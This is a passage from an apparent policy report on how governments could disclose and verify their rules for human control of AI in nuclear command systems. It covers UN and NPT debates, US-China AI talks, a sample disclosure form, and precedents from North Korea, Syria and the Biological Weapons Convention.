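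These replies do not defeat the argument for secrecy about sites, suppliers, training data and error rates, but they are much stronger against secrecy about who has to confirm a warning. China would also find it awkward to refuse such information on principle, since a rule about human confirmation is closer to an intention than to a number. But general statements of intention are the easiest to make without meaning them, so an American delegation should ask China for the procedure behind the intention.

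### Ways to reveal less

The simplest way to reduce the security risk of disclosure is to describe functions without identifying systems. A government can state that an officer confirms every attack warning without naming the software, the supplier or the building. It can also refer to testing standards that companies already use. Perry World House notes that these standards are partly public because so much AI has commercial origins, and citing one reveals less than describing a classified test.

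Even a short description may reveal more now than it would have in the 1980s. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that AI and small satellites do not always make arms control easier, because they help states gather and process information for military purposes as well as for monitoring. A rival's software could combine one seemingly harmless sentence with thousands of budget lines and satellite images. Before releasing a description, a government could have its own analysts try this to see what they can deduce.

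Confidential exchange lets governments share more detail while keeping it from third countries, criminals and the press. It does not protect that detail from the recipient, however, and in talks between two nuclear powers the recipient is the most likely attacker. A confidential promise is also easier to break, because the public does not know about it. A government could get some of the benefits of both publication and confidentiality by publishing the rule and sharing the supporting detail privately.

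Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that would see everything and report only whether a state was keeping its word. This could remove the trade-off, but only if both sides trusted the third party's honesty and its ability to keep spies out, and the Iraqi inspections are a discouraging precedent.

States could also begin by disclosing historical information, which Hartwell and Spilman report other analysts have suggested as an easier first step towards a habit of openness. When the United States declassified the size of its nuclear stockpile in 2010, it released figures going back to 1962. For AI, a government could describe a retired warning program, including the false alarms it produced and how officers caught them. Such an account would be hard to invent, since former officers could contradict it. It would show a rival how the state treats doubtful warnings, but not what its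 current software does. Because nuclear command systems stay in service for decades, officials would have to check that any weakness described in the account no longer existed.

Governments disagree about how much disclosure is worthwhile without inspections. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) summarises a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, where experts from the P5 countries concluded that transparency is ideal but hard to implement. They reasoned that meaningful transparency needs robust verification, which did not look practical in the short term. That standard is too high, because an unverified procedure can still change a rival's estimate if it is hard to fake.

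One of the group's principles is that a state using AI to detect threats should also have another source of input to compare with the AI's results. Following this principle would be a good thing for a government to disclose. The disclosure would carry almost no risk, because an attacker would learn from it that fooling the model would not be enough.

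## Choosing a forum and exchanging the information

A government willing to describe how its officers confirm attack warnings must also decide whom to tell. It could send the description to the United Nations, include it in a report under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), or give it privately to one rival. The choice of forum affects the content, because officials write more cautiously for 193 states than for one. It also determines who can later hold the government to what it said.

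| Forum | Who takes part | Who sees the information | How comparable the answers are | Results on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 members | Everyone | Poorly: free-form replies and speeches | Resolutions, a report with national replies, one informal exchange |
| NPT reports and conferences | The P5 and the treaty's other parties, but not India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan | Everyone | Fairly: common headings, but no question about AI | Human-control pledges in national reports; no agreed text |
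| Closed P5 talks | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | The five governments | Well, if they answer the same questions | A glossary of nuclear terms that predates the AI debate |
| REAIM and the Political Declaration | States that volunteer | Everyone | Poorly: states endorse a text and give no answers | Shared principles |
| US-China talks | Two governments | The two, plus readers of their readouts | Well, if they use one form | The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons; a dialogue and an undefined incident channel |

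### What the General Assembly has asked for

Paragraph 2 of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which Mexico proposed, is the closest thing to a standing request for disclosure. In it, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to "adopt and publish national policies and doctrines" on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These policies should commit them to keeping such systems under human control and oversight, and to ensuring that the systems never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly also asks them to report voluntarily to "relevant forums" on how they carry this out, as far as national security allows.

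"Operationalizing" is the hardest requirement in the paragraph to meet. All of the P5 have affirmed human control in some form, which a government can do in one sentence. To operationalise it, a government would have to publish a rule, such as requiring an officer to check a model's warning against data the model has not processed. None of the pledges compared earlier contains such a rule.

A reluctant government could easily avoid the request. It is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", so India and Pakistan, which are outside the P5, could say it does not apply to them. The Assembly also set no deadline or format and named no office to receive the documents. Switzerland voted for the text but complained that it did not set out the follow-up work concretely enough, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). All members vote on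 disarmament drafts in this committee before the full Assembly does.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the committee voted 115 to 8 in favour, with 44 abstentions. He dates the vote to 6 November 2025, but this must be wrong for the nuclear resolution, because delegates were already explaining their votes on it on 3 November.

The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against the text. A compiler can find the three Western powers' reasons in a joint explanation that France had delivered the previous Friday, to which the American delegate referred colleagues. Russia's dislike of international language on human control would explain its vote, but that is an inference from its other statements. Klare does not list all eight opponents, so a compiler needs the UN's roll call to see how China, Israel, North Korea and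 Pakistan voted. Egypt's delegate said that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition to seek agreement and that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", which suggests that China did not vote for it either.

India abstained. Its delegate said that humans would make the decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject involving concepts on which states had no common understanding. India also thought AI might improve these systems and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also abstained, saying that the text had to balance risks and opportunities.

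India's explanation also changes the country's entry in the baseline. It covers only decisions "to use" nuclear weapons, but three months later the foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament that decisions "regarding" them would remain under human control. Either India widened its pledge between the two statements or two officials phrased the same policy differently. Before asking which, a compiler should check the transcript against the delegation's written statement.

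Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, met much less resistance. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, so the other five nuclear-armed states did not oppose it. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but its delegation now said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. That objection applies to almost any UN process on AI.

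The resolution led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first UN gathering of its kind. The United States did not attend. Government and academic experts described current uses, such as software that helps select targets or recommends courses of action to commanders. Most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare, though many participants said humans must make decisions on nuclear use, and some warned about AI in nuclear command.

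The participants considered steps ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. The participants broadly agreed that more consultations would be useful but reached no other consensus. The discussion provides little material for a disclosure baseline, because governments mostly debated what to do about military AI and few described their own practices. The opposition to binding measures matters less for an information exchange, which can be voluntary.

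Both subjects were due to return to the General Assembly in autumn 2026. The UN's disarmament office had to summarise the Geneva discussions for that session, and resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the session's provisional agenda. The First Committee's records from October and November 2026 are the next place to look for new statements. If a state explains the same vote two years in a row, a compiler can compare the two dated texts.

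### The NPT, the P5 and the voluntary declarations

National reports under the NPT have so far provided better material than the UN debates. The P5 agreed on common headings for these reports before the 2015 review conference, and governments write the reports knowing that other states will quote them. Russia's first clear statement on human control and the latest American one both appeared in reports for the 2026 conference. But none of the headings covers AI, so each government decides whether to raise it and which parts of the subject to address.

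The 2026 conference could have made the nuclear-weapon states' reports more useful. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft provided for structured, in-person discussion of the reports at the next review conference. Other governments could then have asked Russia in public how its "decisive human involvement" applies to Perimeter, its semi-automatic launch system. The conference did not adopt the draft on 22 May, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme that Iran would not accept. The next preparatory meeting is not until 2028 and the next conference not until 2031, while AI changes every few months.

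By then, the passage on AI in nuclear command had already been reduced from a call for effective human control to a general reference to emerging technologies. Rauf reported that Russia alone had opposed the passage, but no other published account seems to confirm this. Flatoff and Kimball link two late deletions to apparent Russian objections, but the deleted paragraphs concerned North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. They also describe all five nuclear powers working together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, which is closer to ICAN France's account.

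Russia very probably objected, given its vote on resolution 80/23 and its complaints about the vocabulary of human control, but the claim that it alone objected is doubtful. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had voted six months earlier against a text that demanded human control over nuclear command. They may have had other reasons for that vote, but they may also have been content to let Russia object. An entry should attribute the claim to Rauf until a delegation confirms it.

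A closed meeting of the P5 would suit sensitive questions better than a conference of 130 states. The five have worked this way before, when they compiled their 2015 glossary in all four of their languages and when they explained their nuclear doctrines to one another in private. They have published almost nothing of those explanations. A second edition of the glossary with a dozen entries on AI would be a modest and useful project.

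The main obstacle to P5 talks is currently political. On 21 May 2026, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly encouraged all five states to begin multilateral talks on strategic stability, partly to increase transparency. China had already refused in April, when its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference that such proposals were an attempt to shift the responsibilities of the country with the largest arsenal onto others, and that "China has no interest in them". The refusal concerned nuclear arms control as a whole, so China might still accept a narrower exchange on AI if nobody presented it as the start of arms control talks.

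The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and the American-led Political Declaration of 2023 work best for states that already agree. Governments endorse a text that others have drafted, so a compiler learns who signed but little about what any signatory does. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the Declaration or the 2024 REAIM Blueprint. At the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the final declaration. These meetings help friendly armed forces compare training and testing practices, but the rivals most likely to misread each other are not answering questions there.

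### From Geneva to Washington: the US-China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint text. According to their separate readouts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons followed six months later.

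The 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. President Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September, and by 26 September, the day after his visit ended, both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

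The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both texts, which match almost line for line.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
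|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
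| Military or nuclear use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The parallel wording suggests that officials negotiated a common text and each side then substituted its own term. The difference between "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the other is probably an accident of drafting, although only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the discussions in New York apparently counted as an earlier one.

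The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text published a day later does not use the term, and neither does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A compiler should therefore record the agreement on the term as an American claim and note that the Chinese documents do not use it.

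President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese text probably refer to the same technology. But researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people. If an old image-recognition program in a warning centre mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack, a Chinese officer could call this an AI incident, while an American officer who understood "SI" in the researchers' sense could say that the channel did not cover it. The governments could prevent this disagreement by adding one sentence confirming that the two terms have the same meaning.

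They also have to decide what the channel is for. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would be useful if a company's model broke into foreign computers and the company noticed first. They would be less useful after a collision between an autonomous vessel and a warship, because the other side would already know about the incident and would want to ask a question.

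### Whether military or nuclear AI is on the agenda

The stated purpose of the dialogue, to discuss "risks and benefits", could cover almost any subject. Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release, and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Pre-release testing mainly concerns companies and their regulators. A delegation could raise nuclear command under the heading of human judgement, but Bessent did not mention it.

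The presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This statement covers all AI and mentions neither armed forces nor nuclear weapons. Xinhua presents it as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two presidents.

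Bessent gave a different account on American television the next day. He said the two sides had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but in the same interview he twice limited this to "major" military actions or operations. A rule about any military decision would affect thousands of routine choices a day, from scheduling repairs to aiming air defences, whereas a rule about major operations might apply a few times a year.

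A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so on Bessent's account the agreement would rule out a launch without human involvement. It would not cover attack assessment, since judging whether missiles are incoming is not an operation. On nuclear weapons, the agreement therefore adds little to the Lima sentence. The evidence for it is also weaker, because Lima produced two nearly identical readouts, while Shenzhen produced a cabinet member's interview and a Chinese text that does not mention the subject.

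If Bessent is right, military AI has come up between the presidents, but neither government has publicly put AI in nuclear command on the dialogue's agenda. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a round of the AI dialogue. The entry for the November exchange should stay open until one of the governments publishes a date and a list of participants.

A separate track between the armed forces may suit the subject better. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced in September that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their militaries. Officers who would use those communications are more likely than treasury officials to know who confirms a missile warning.

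### A one-page form for a first exchange

The form below is an invented example for the United States and China. It starts with terms and incidents, for the reasons given in the earlier ranking of information categories, followed by a few questions about human control. It leaves out the contested list of NC3 functions that use AI, which the two countries could add later if the first exchange went well.

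| No. | Question | Form of answer | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which civilian and military offices supplied these answers, and on what date? | Names and date | Public |
| 2 | Does "AI" in your answers include programs whose rules people wrote? Does "SI" mean the same as "AI"? | Yes, no or declined, for each | Public |
| 3 | Which of these does your term for nuclear command cover: sensors, attack assessment, planning, advice to leaders, transmission of orders? | Tick each that applies | Public |
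| 4 | Which events will you report: (a) your model enters the other side's networks without orders; (b) your autonomous craft approaches its forces without orders; (c) AI contributes to a false missile warning that changes your alert level? | Yes, no or declined, for each | Public |
| 5 | Which office answers calls, and within how many hours will it give a first reply? | Contact and number | Private |
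| 6 | What may that office say before it receives instructions? | Up to 50 words | Private |
| 7 | Does a person confirm every attack warning before it reaches the national leadership? | Yes, no or declined | Public |
| 8 | Can that person consult sensor data that no AI has processed? | Yes, no or declined | Private |
| 9 | Which document sets the rule in question 7? | Title and date, or declined | Public |
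| 10 | Within how many days will you report a change to any answer? | Number | Public |

A government may answer "Declined" so that a reader can tell a refusal from an oversight. Each government should fill in the form in its own language, and translators from both sides should agree on the questions before anyone answers them. They would need to settle, for example, whether the Chinese word for "confirm" in question 7 means approving a warning or acknowledging its arrival.

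The delegations should hand over their answers at the same time. Otherwise, the side that waits can copy the other's level of detail, or change a "yes" to "declined" after seeing how little the other has revealed. The Soviet delegation gained this kind of advantage in the 1970s by letting the Americans name the figures first. Completing a practice form for a fictional country would also help, since officials often discover what a question means only when they try to answer it.

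### What each side would probably decline

No government has seen this form, so what follows is a guess from the two countries' published positions.

Washington could answer questions 2 and 3 from existing documents, although it would probably want "SI" in the title. It has promised human involvement in informing the president's decisions, so it would probably answer "yes" to question 7. It would be less willing to name the document that question 9 asks for if the working rule is classified, as the annex to this year's presidential memorandum on military AI is. It is most likely to refuse 4(c), because a report of a false warning would show a rival what kind of event confuses American sensors, and because the channel Washington proposed was for incidents involving advanced models.

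The White House would also reject anything that looked like a restriction. ChinaTechNews.com reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. None of the ten questions limits what a state may build, and American negotiators would need to make that clear at home.

China would probably start refusing to answer at question 6. Carla Freeman's account of unanswered calls during the 2023 balloon incident suggests that a Chinese duty officer may have no authority to say anything before the leadership decides. Even so, an answer such as "the office will confirm receipt within two hours and say nothing more" would be useful, because an American officer who knew of this practice would be less likely to read silence as hostility.

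Question 7 would be harder for Beijing to answer than for Washington, because China has never accepted wording about the steps that inform a nuclear decision. China might reply with the general principle that humans bear ultimate responsibility. The entry should then read "declined", with the reply attached. China has a reason not to answer question 8 even if AI is not involved. Its early-warning network is newer than the American one, and an honest answer might reveal how few independent sources its officers have.

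Beijing may also insist that the United States answer first because it has more weapons. Simultaneous delivery would not satisfy that demand, but Washington could publish its answers to questions 2 and 3 beforehand. Almost everything in those answers is already public in American doctrine, and publishing them early would test whether China's objection is really about the order.

### Starting with two states or with many

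The United States is the main reason to start with a bilateral exchange. It voted against both UN resolutions and stayed away from the June exchange, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States would probably not answer a UN questionnaire, which would give China a good excuse not to answer either. China has also been more forthcoming in bilateral settings. It accepted the Lima sentence but not the REAIM Blueprint, and since 2009 it has had an agreement with Russia to give notice of ballistic missile launches.

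India and Pakistan provide an even more encouraging precedent. Under an agreement signed in 1988, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992, through several military crises. They do not publish the lists, and each side can suspect that the other's is incomplete. The exchange has continued partly because it is short, happens on a fixed date and does not require good relations.

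A two-state exchange has drawbacks, however. Russia, which has the best-known semi-automatic launch system, would not have to answer any questions. Definitions that suit the United States and China might fit Indian or Pakistani forces badly, and India and Pakistan could fairly object to adopting them later. The US-China talks also depend on a trade relationship that could deteriorate quickly. Wu reports that in September the two presidents extended their tariff truce by only two months, and a dialogue that began among trade negotiators could end if they quarrel.

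States without nuclear weapons would have no part in the exchange, although a nuclear war would affect them too. Zimbabwe's delegate argued in the First Committee that nuclear powers should account for themselves to the entire international community. This is a stronger reason to publish as many of the answers as possible than to delay the exchange until every state can join, because states whose forces meet at sea would have to keep guessing in the meantime.

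One advantage of large forums over private exchanges is that a vote puts the same text before every government in the same week. India might not have stated its position on nuclear decisions in November 2025 if Mexico had not forced it to vote. Large forums also produce weaker texts, and even Mexico's concessions did not win over the nuclear powers. But a resolution they oppose can be almost as useful for collecting statements as one they support, provided they explain their votes.

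The two approaches can be combined if the United States and China start with a form that other states can use. They could keep their answers to questions 5, 6 and 8 private and send the rest to the UN, which would partly meet paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23, even though the United States voted against the resolution. Britain and France could then fill in the same form with little extra work, since they have already made the 2022 pledge. Russia would find it harder to dismiss a format that China had used than one from a Western working paper. India and Pakistan could adapt the form for their own exchange without joining anyone else's.

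Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. One sentence from them approving a blank form and setting a date for handing over the completed version would be enough for their officers to begin. The two leaders would not need to settle any of the answers at the summit.

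## Checking declarations and keeping them current

If Chinese and American officers exchange completed forms, each side will want to know how far to believe the other's answers, but neither will let the other inspect its command posts. Each side can still compare the answers with other evidence. A declaration about who confirms a warning, for example, should be consistent with what the same government has written before, what it buys, how its forces train and what its suppliers publish. An inconsistency does not prove that the government lied, but it gives the other side something specific to ask about.

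### Testing an answer from outside

The easiest way to check a declaration is to compare it with earlier official texts. The Arms Control Association quotes two commanders of American nuclear forces. In October 2024 one said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage", and in March 2026 his successor said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission. Testimony in 2025 called AI central to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These three statements do not establish a steady advance of AI into nuclear command, because the 2025 testimony concerned NC3, while the 2026 statement concerned the work of a whole headquarters, including the analysis of "vast data streams". If Washington declared that no AI takes part in attack assessment, the 2026 statement would not contradict it, though a rival could fairly ask which data streams the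 commander meant.

Budgets and procurement notices can reveal programs that a government has denied having, and analysts can also use them to test its claims about safeguards. If officers really check every warning against data that no model has processed, the armed forces must fund posts, training courses and equipment for them every year. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) put the number of separate acquisition programs in American NC3 at more than 200, so an analyst has many budget lines to search and cannot see the classified ones.

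Exercises allow a rough check on timing. A crew that raises its alert level seconds after a simulated launch has probably not consulted a second source. But outsiders see only radio traffic and movements, and the organisers may have told the crew in advance when the warning would come.

States can use satellites and other national technical means to watch an autonomous vessel or count the radars that feed a warning centre. Parties to the missile treaties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, a commitment that Hartwell and Spilman trace from the ABM Treaty to New START. That promise would be hard to extend to software. A state would usually have to break into a rival's network to read its code, and officers who found an intruder in their nuclear command system could not easily tell whether the intruder was copying files or preparing to disable the system.

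Questions in talks work best when the questioner already knows part of the answer. A delegation might ask which office wrote a rule whose title it has seen in a budget document. It can also ask diplomats and military officers the same question in separate meetings. Different answers may only mean that the diplomats don't know, but that is still worth recording.

### What AI suppliers publish

Changes to AI companies' published terms of use can give early notice of changes in military use. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with the company, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". It announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. After those announcements, nobody could credibly declare that the American armed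 forces had no dealings with the makers of large language models. The announcements would not contradict a declaration that no such model helps to plan nuclear strikes, because "warfighting" may or may not include that work.

Companies' use policies are weaker evidence than contracts, because a company can grant a government exceptions and a government can press for limits to be removed. The Pentagon did the latter in January 2026, when it demanded "any lawful use" from its vendors. A saved copy of a published policy shows what the company was willing to allow on the date it was saved. But a contract that permits every lawful use doesn't show which uses the armed forces have chosen.

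China's armed forces publish some of their procurement notices too, and researchers at Georgetown University have collected thousands of AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. These list sellers and stated purposes, though the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear. The notices may also omit open-weight models, because anyone can download their files without a contract.

None of these methods can establish which model runs inside a classified network. A contract lists the supplier and price, but not where engineers installed the model, which version is running, or whether its output reaches a warning officer. The supplier may not know either once a copy is running on a network with no outside connection. The Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 specialists, some from the executive branch, but its unclassified summary does not make clear whether the United States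 is considering generative AI for its nuclear forces.

### North Korea's 90 grams

Three older declaration regimes show how the record differs when outsiders can measure what states declare, can inspect it with difficulty, or cannot check it at all.

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, took effect in April 1992. In its first report, on 4 May, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

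Inspectors took samples from the plant's equipment and waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three. A single separation campaign would have left material of one age, but the inspectors found several, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

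The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared in American satellite images and seemed to hold waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1994 its operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors record where each had sat in the reactor, which destroyed the best remaining evidence. American intelligence agencies thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs, but nobody outside North Korea has established the amount.

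North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the treaty, then left in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. It expelled the last IAEA inspectors in April 2009. The IAEA has since relied mainly on satellite images. In 2025 it reported a new building at the Yongbyon nuclear site that resembled a suspected enrichment plant its inspectors had never entered.

### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared its stockpile to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty. Other states destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the declaration was incomplete. President Assad's government amended it 20 times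 without satisfying the inspectors, according to UN News (2025).

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues that inspectors have raised since 2014, of which 7 are resolved and 19 remain open. The open ones involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

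After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government opened sites and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents in one delivery, but evidence still disappeared. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that in August 2025 former weapons experts disclosed 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the authorities to leave them in place. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

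In May 2026 inspectors working with the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting, inspectors then found that the inventories matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August. They had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014.

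DW reported that on 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council restored the voting and other rights Syria had lost in 2021, by consensus and with 67 sponsors. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Abdulghany, points out that this did not certify the declaration as complete. Nineteen issues were still open on 29 June, the same number as a year earlier. In *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, Ibrahim (2026) reported on 24 November that inspectors had identified more suspected weapons equipment early that month.

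Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW had dragged the matter out for more than ten years for political reasons. The bombs found in May are strong evidence against that charge. The number of open issues did not change that year, but it is a poor measure of progress because inspectors learned a great deal. A government that wants to correct its predecessor's declaration may not know what the predecessor hid.

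### The yearly biological weapons reports

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification. Since 1987 its parties have instead exchanged yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and defence research. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention collapsed in 2001.

Participation is partial but improving. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence building measures* that fewer than half the parties reported in any year before 2021. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), another automatic transcript, the head of the treaty's secretariat says that a record 113 parties, about 60 per cent, reported for 2024. A further 102 reports had arrived by mid-August 2025. Thirty-five states had never filed one, down from 62 in 2020.

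Few people read the reports. About 65 per cent of the reports filed in 2025 were open only to other governments. When the secretariat polled about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent said they hardly ever did, and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. These officials were their countries' contact points for the treaty, so other people probably read the reports even less. Shearer and colleagues add that no body has the formal capacity to compile and analyse the data.

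Regular filing does not guarantee honesty. The Soviet Union filed reports while running a large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in its 1992 report. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed every year since 1989. The United States objects in its compliance reports that none of these filings mentions the offensive programme it believes China once had, and China denies having had one. The secretariat's head cautioned that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

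BWC parties have not substantially changed the forms since 1991. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the December 2025 meeting could not agree on its programme of work. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates in August 2026 still disputing how to handle proposals for updating the reports, including a Russian one on military laboratories abroad. The working group's last session opens on 7 December, before a review conference in 2027.

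### Writing an AI declaration that could be proved wrong

North Korea's false declaration was useful because it was specific. It described a single reprocessing campaign, the year it took place and the amount of plutonium it yielded, and inspectors could test each claim. By contrast, almost nothing short of a machine-ordered launch could contradict the statement "humans remain in control of our nuclear weapons."

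A specific declaration gives other states something to check. Suppose a government declared, "Since 1 March, an officer at every warning centre has confirmed each alert after consulting data that no model has processed." A training manual, an accident inquiry, a former officer or a budget without the necessary posts could each contradict that. Even an incomplete declaration helps, because if it names three warning centres, other states can ask about a fourth that appears in satellite images.

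The comparison with plutonium is limited because inspectors can determine plutonium's age from a sample, while engineers can delete a model and leave nothing to sample. Evidence against an AI declaration would come mostly from documents and people, like the tip about the Syrian cylinders, and it might disappear just as quickly.

Governments could reduce that risk with a sealed record. Each would run its rule on confirming warnings through a hash function, a calculation that turns a document into a short code, and give the other side only the code. With a good hash function, nobody can recover the text from the code, provided officials first add random characters to the document so that the other side cannot test guesses. In a later dispute, the government could show the document and the other side could repeat the calculation. Matching codes would prove that nobody had rewritten the rule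 since the exchange, but not that officers had obeyed it.

States also need a body that can rule on whether a declaration is false. The IAEA and the OPCW each have a governing board that can declare a state in breach. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) finds no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for the promise to keep a human in the loop. A state that finds a contradiction in an AI declaration would do well to raise it first as a private question, because North Korea responded to exposure by announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and because honest mistakes can look the same as deception from outside.

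### How a true entry goes out of date

Declarations go out of date fastest through software changes. A government may truthfully declare in January that a model only sorts satellite images, but an update in June may let the same program send alerts to a warning centre. The building, the supplier and the program's name could all stay the same.

Renaming can make a continuing activity look as if it has stopped. The Pentagon merged its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, so anyone who searches later budgets for the old name could conclude that the work had ended. Web pages also disappear for routine reasons. Each new American administration replaces the White House website, and the National Archives keeps the old pages at another address. A missing page is therefore not evidence that a policy has been withdrawn unless an official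 document withdraws it.

New administrations revise policies, and the results can be confusing, as with the American rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions. In the table, the first digit of the version number rises when a rule that binds officials begins or ends, and the second rises when only the wording changes.

| Version | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2022 | The Nuclear Posture Review promises a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions |
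| 2.0 | October 2024 | A framework issued with President Biden's AI memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to remove that human |
| 3.0 | December 2024 | Congress writes a narrower statement of policy into section 1638 of the defence act |
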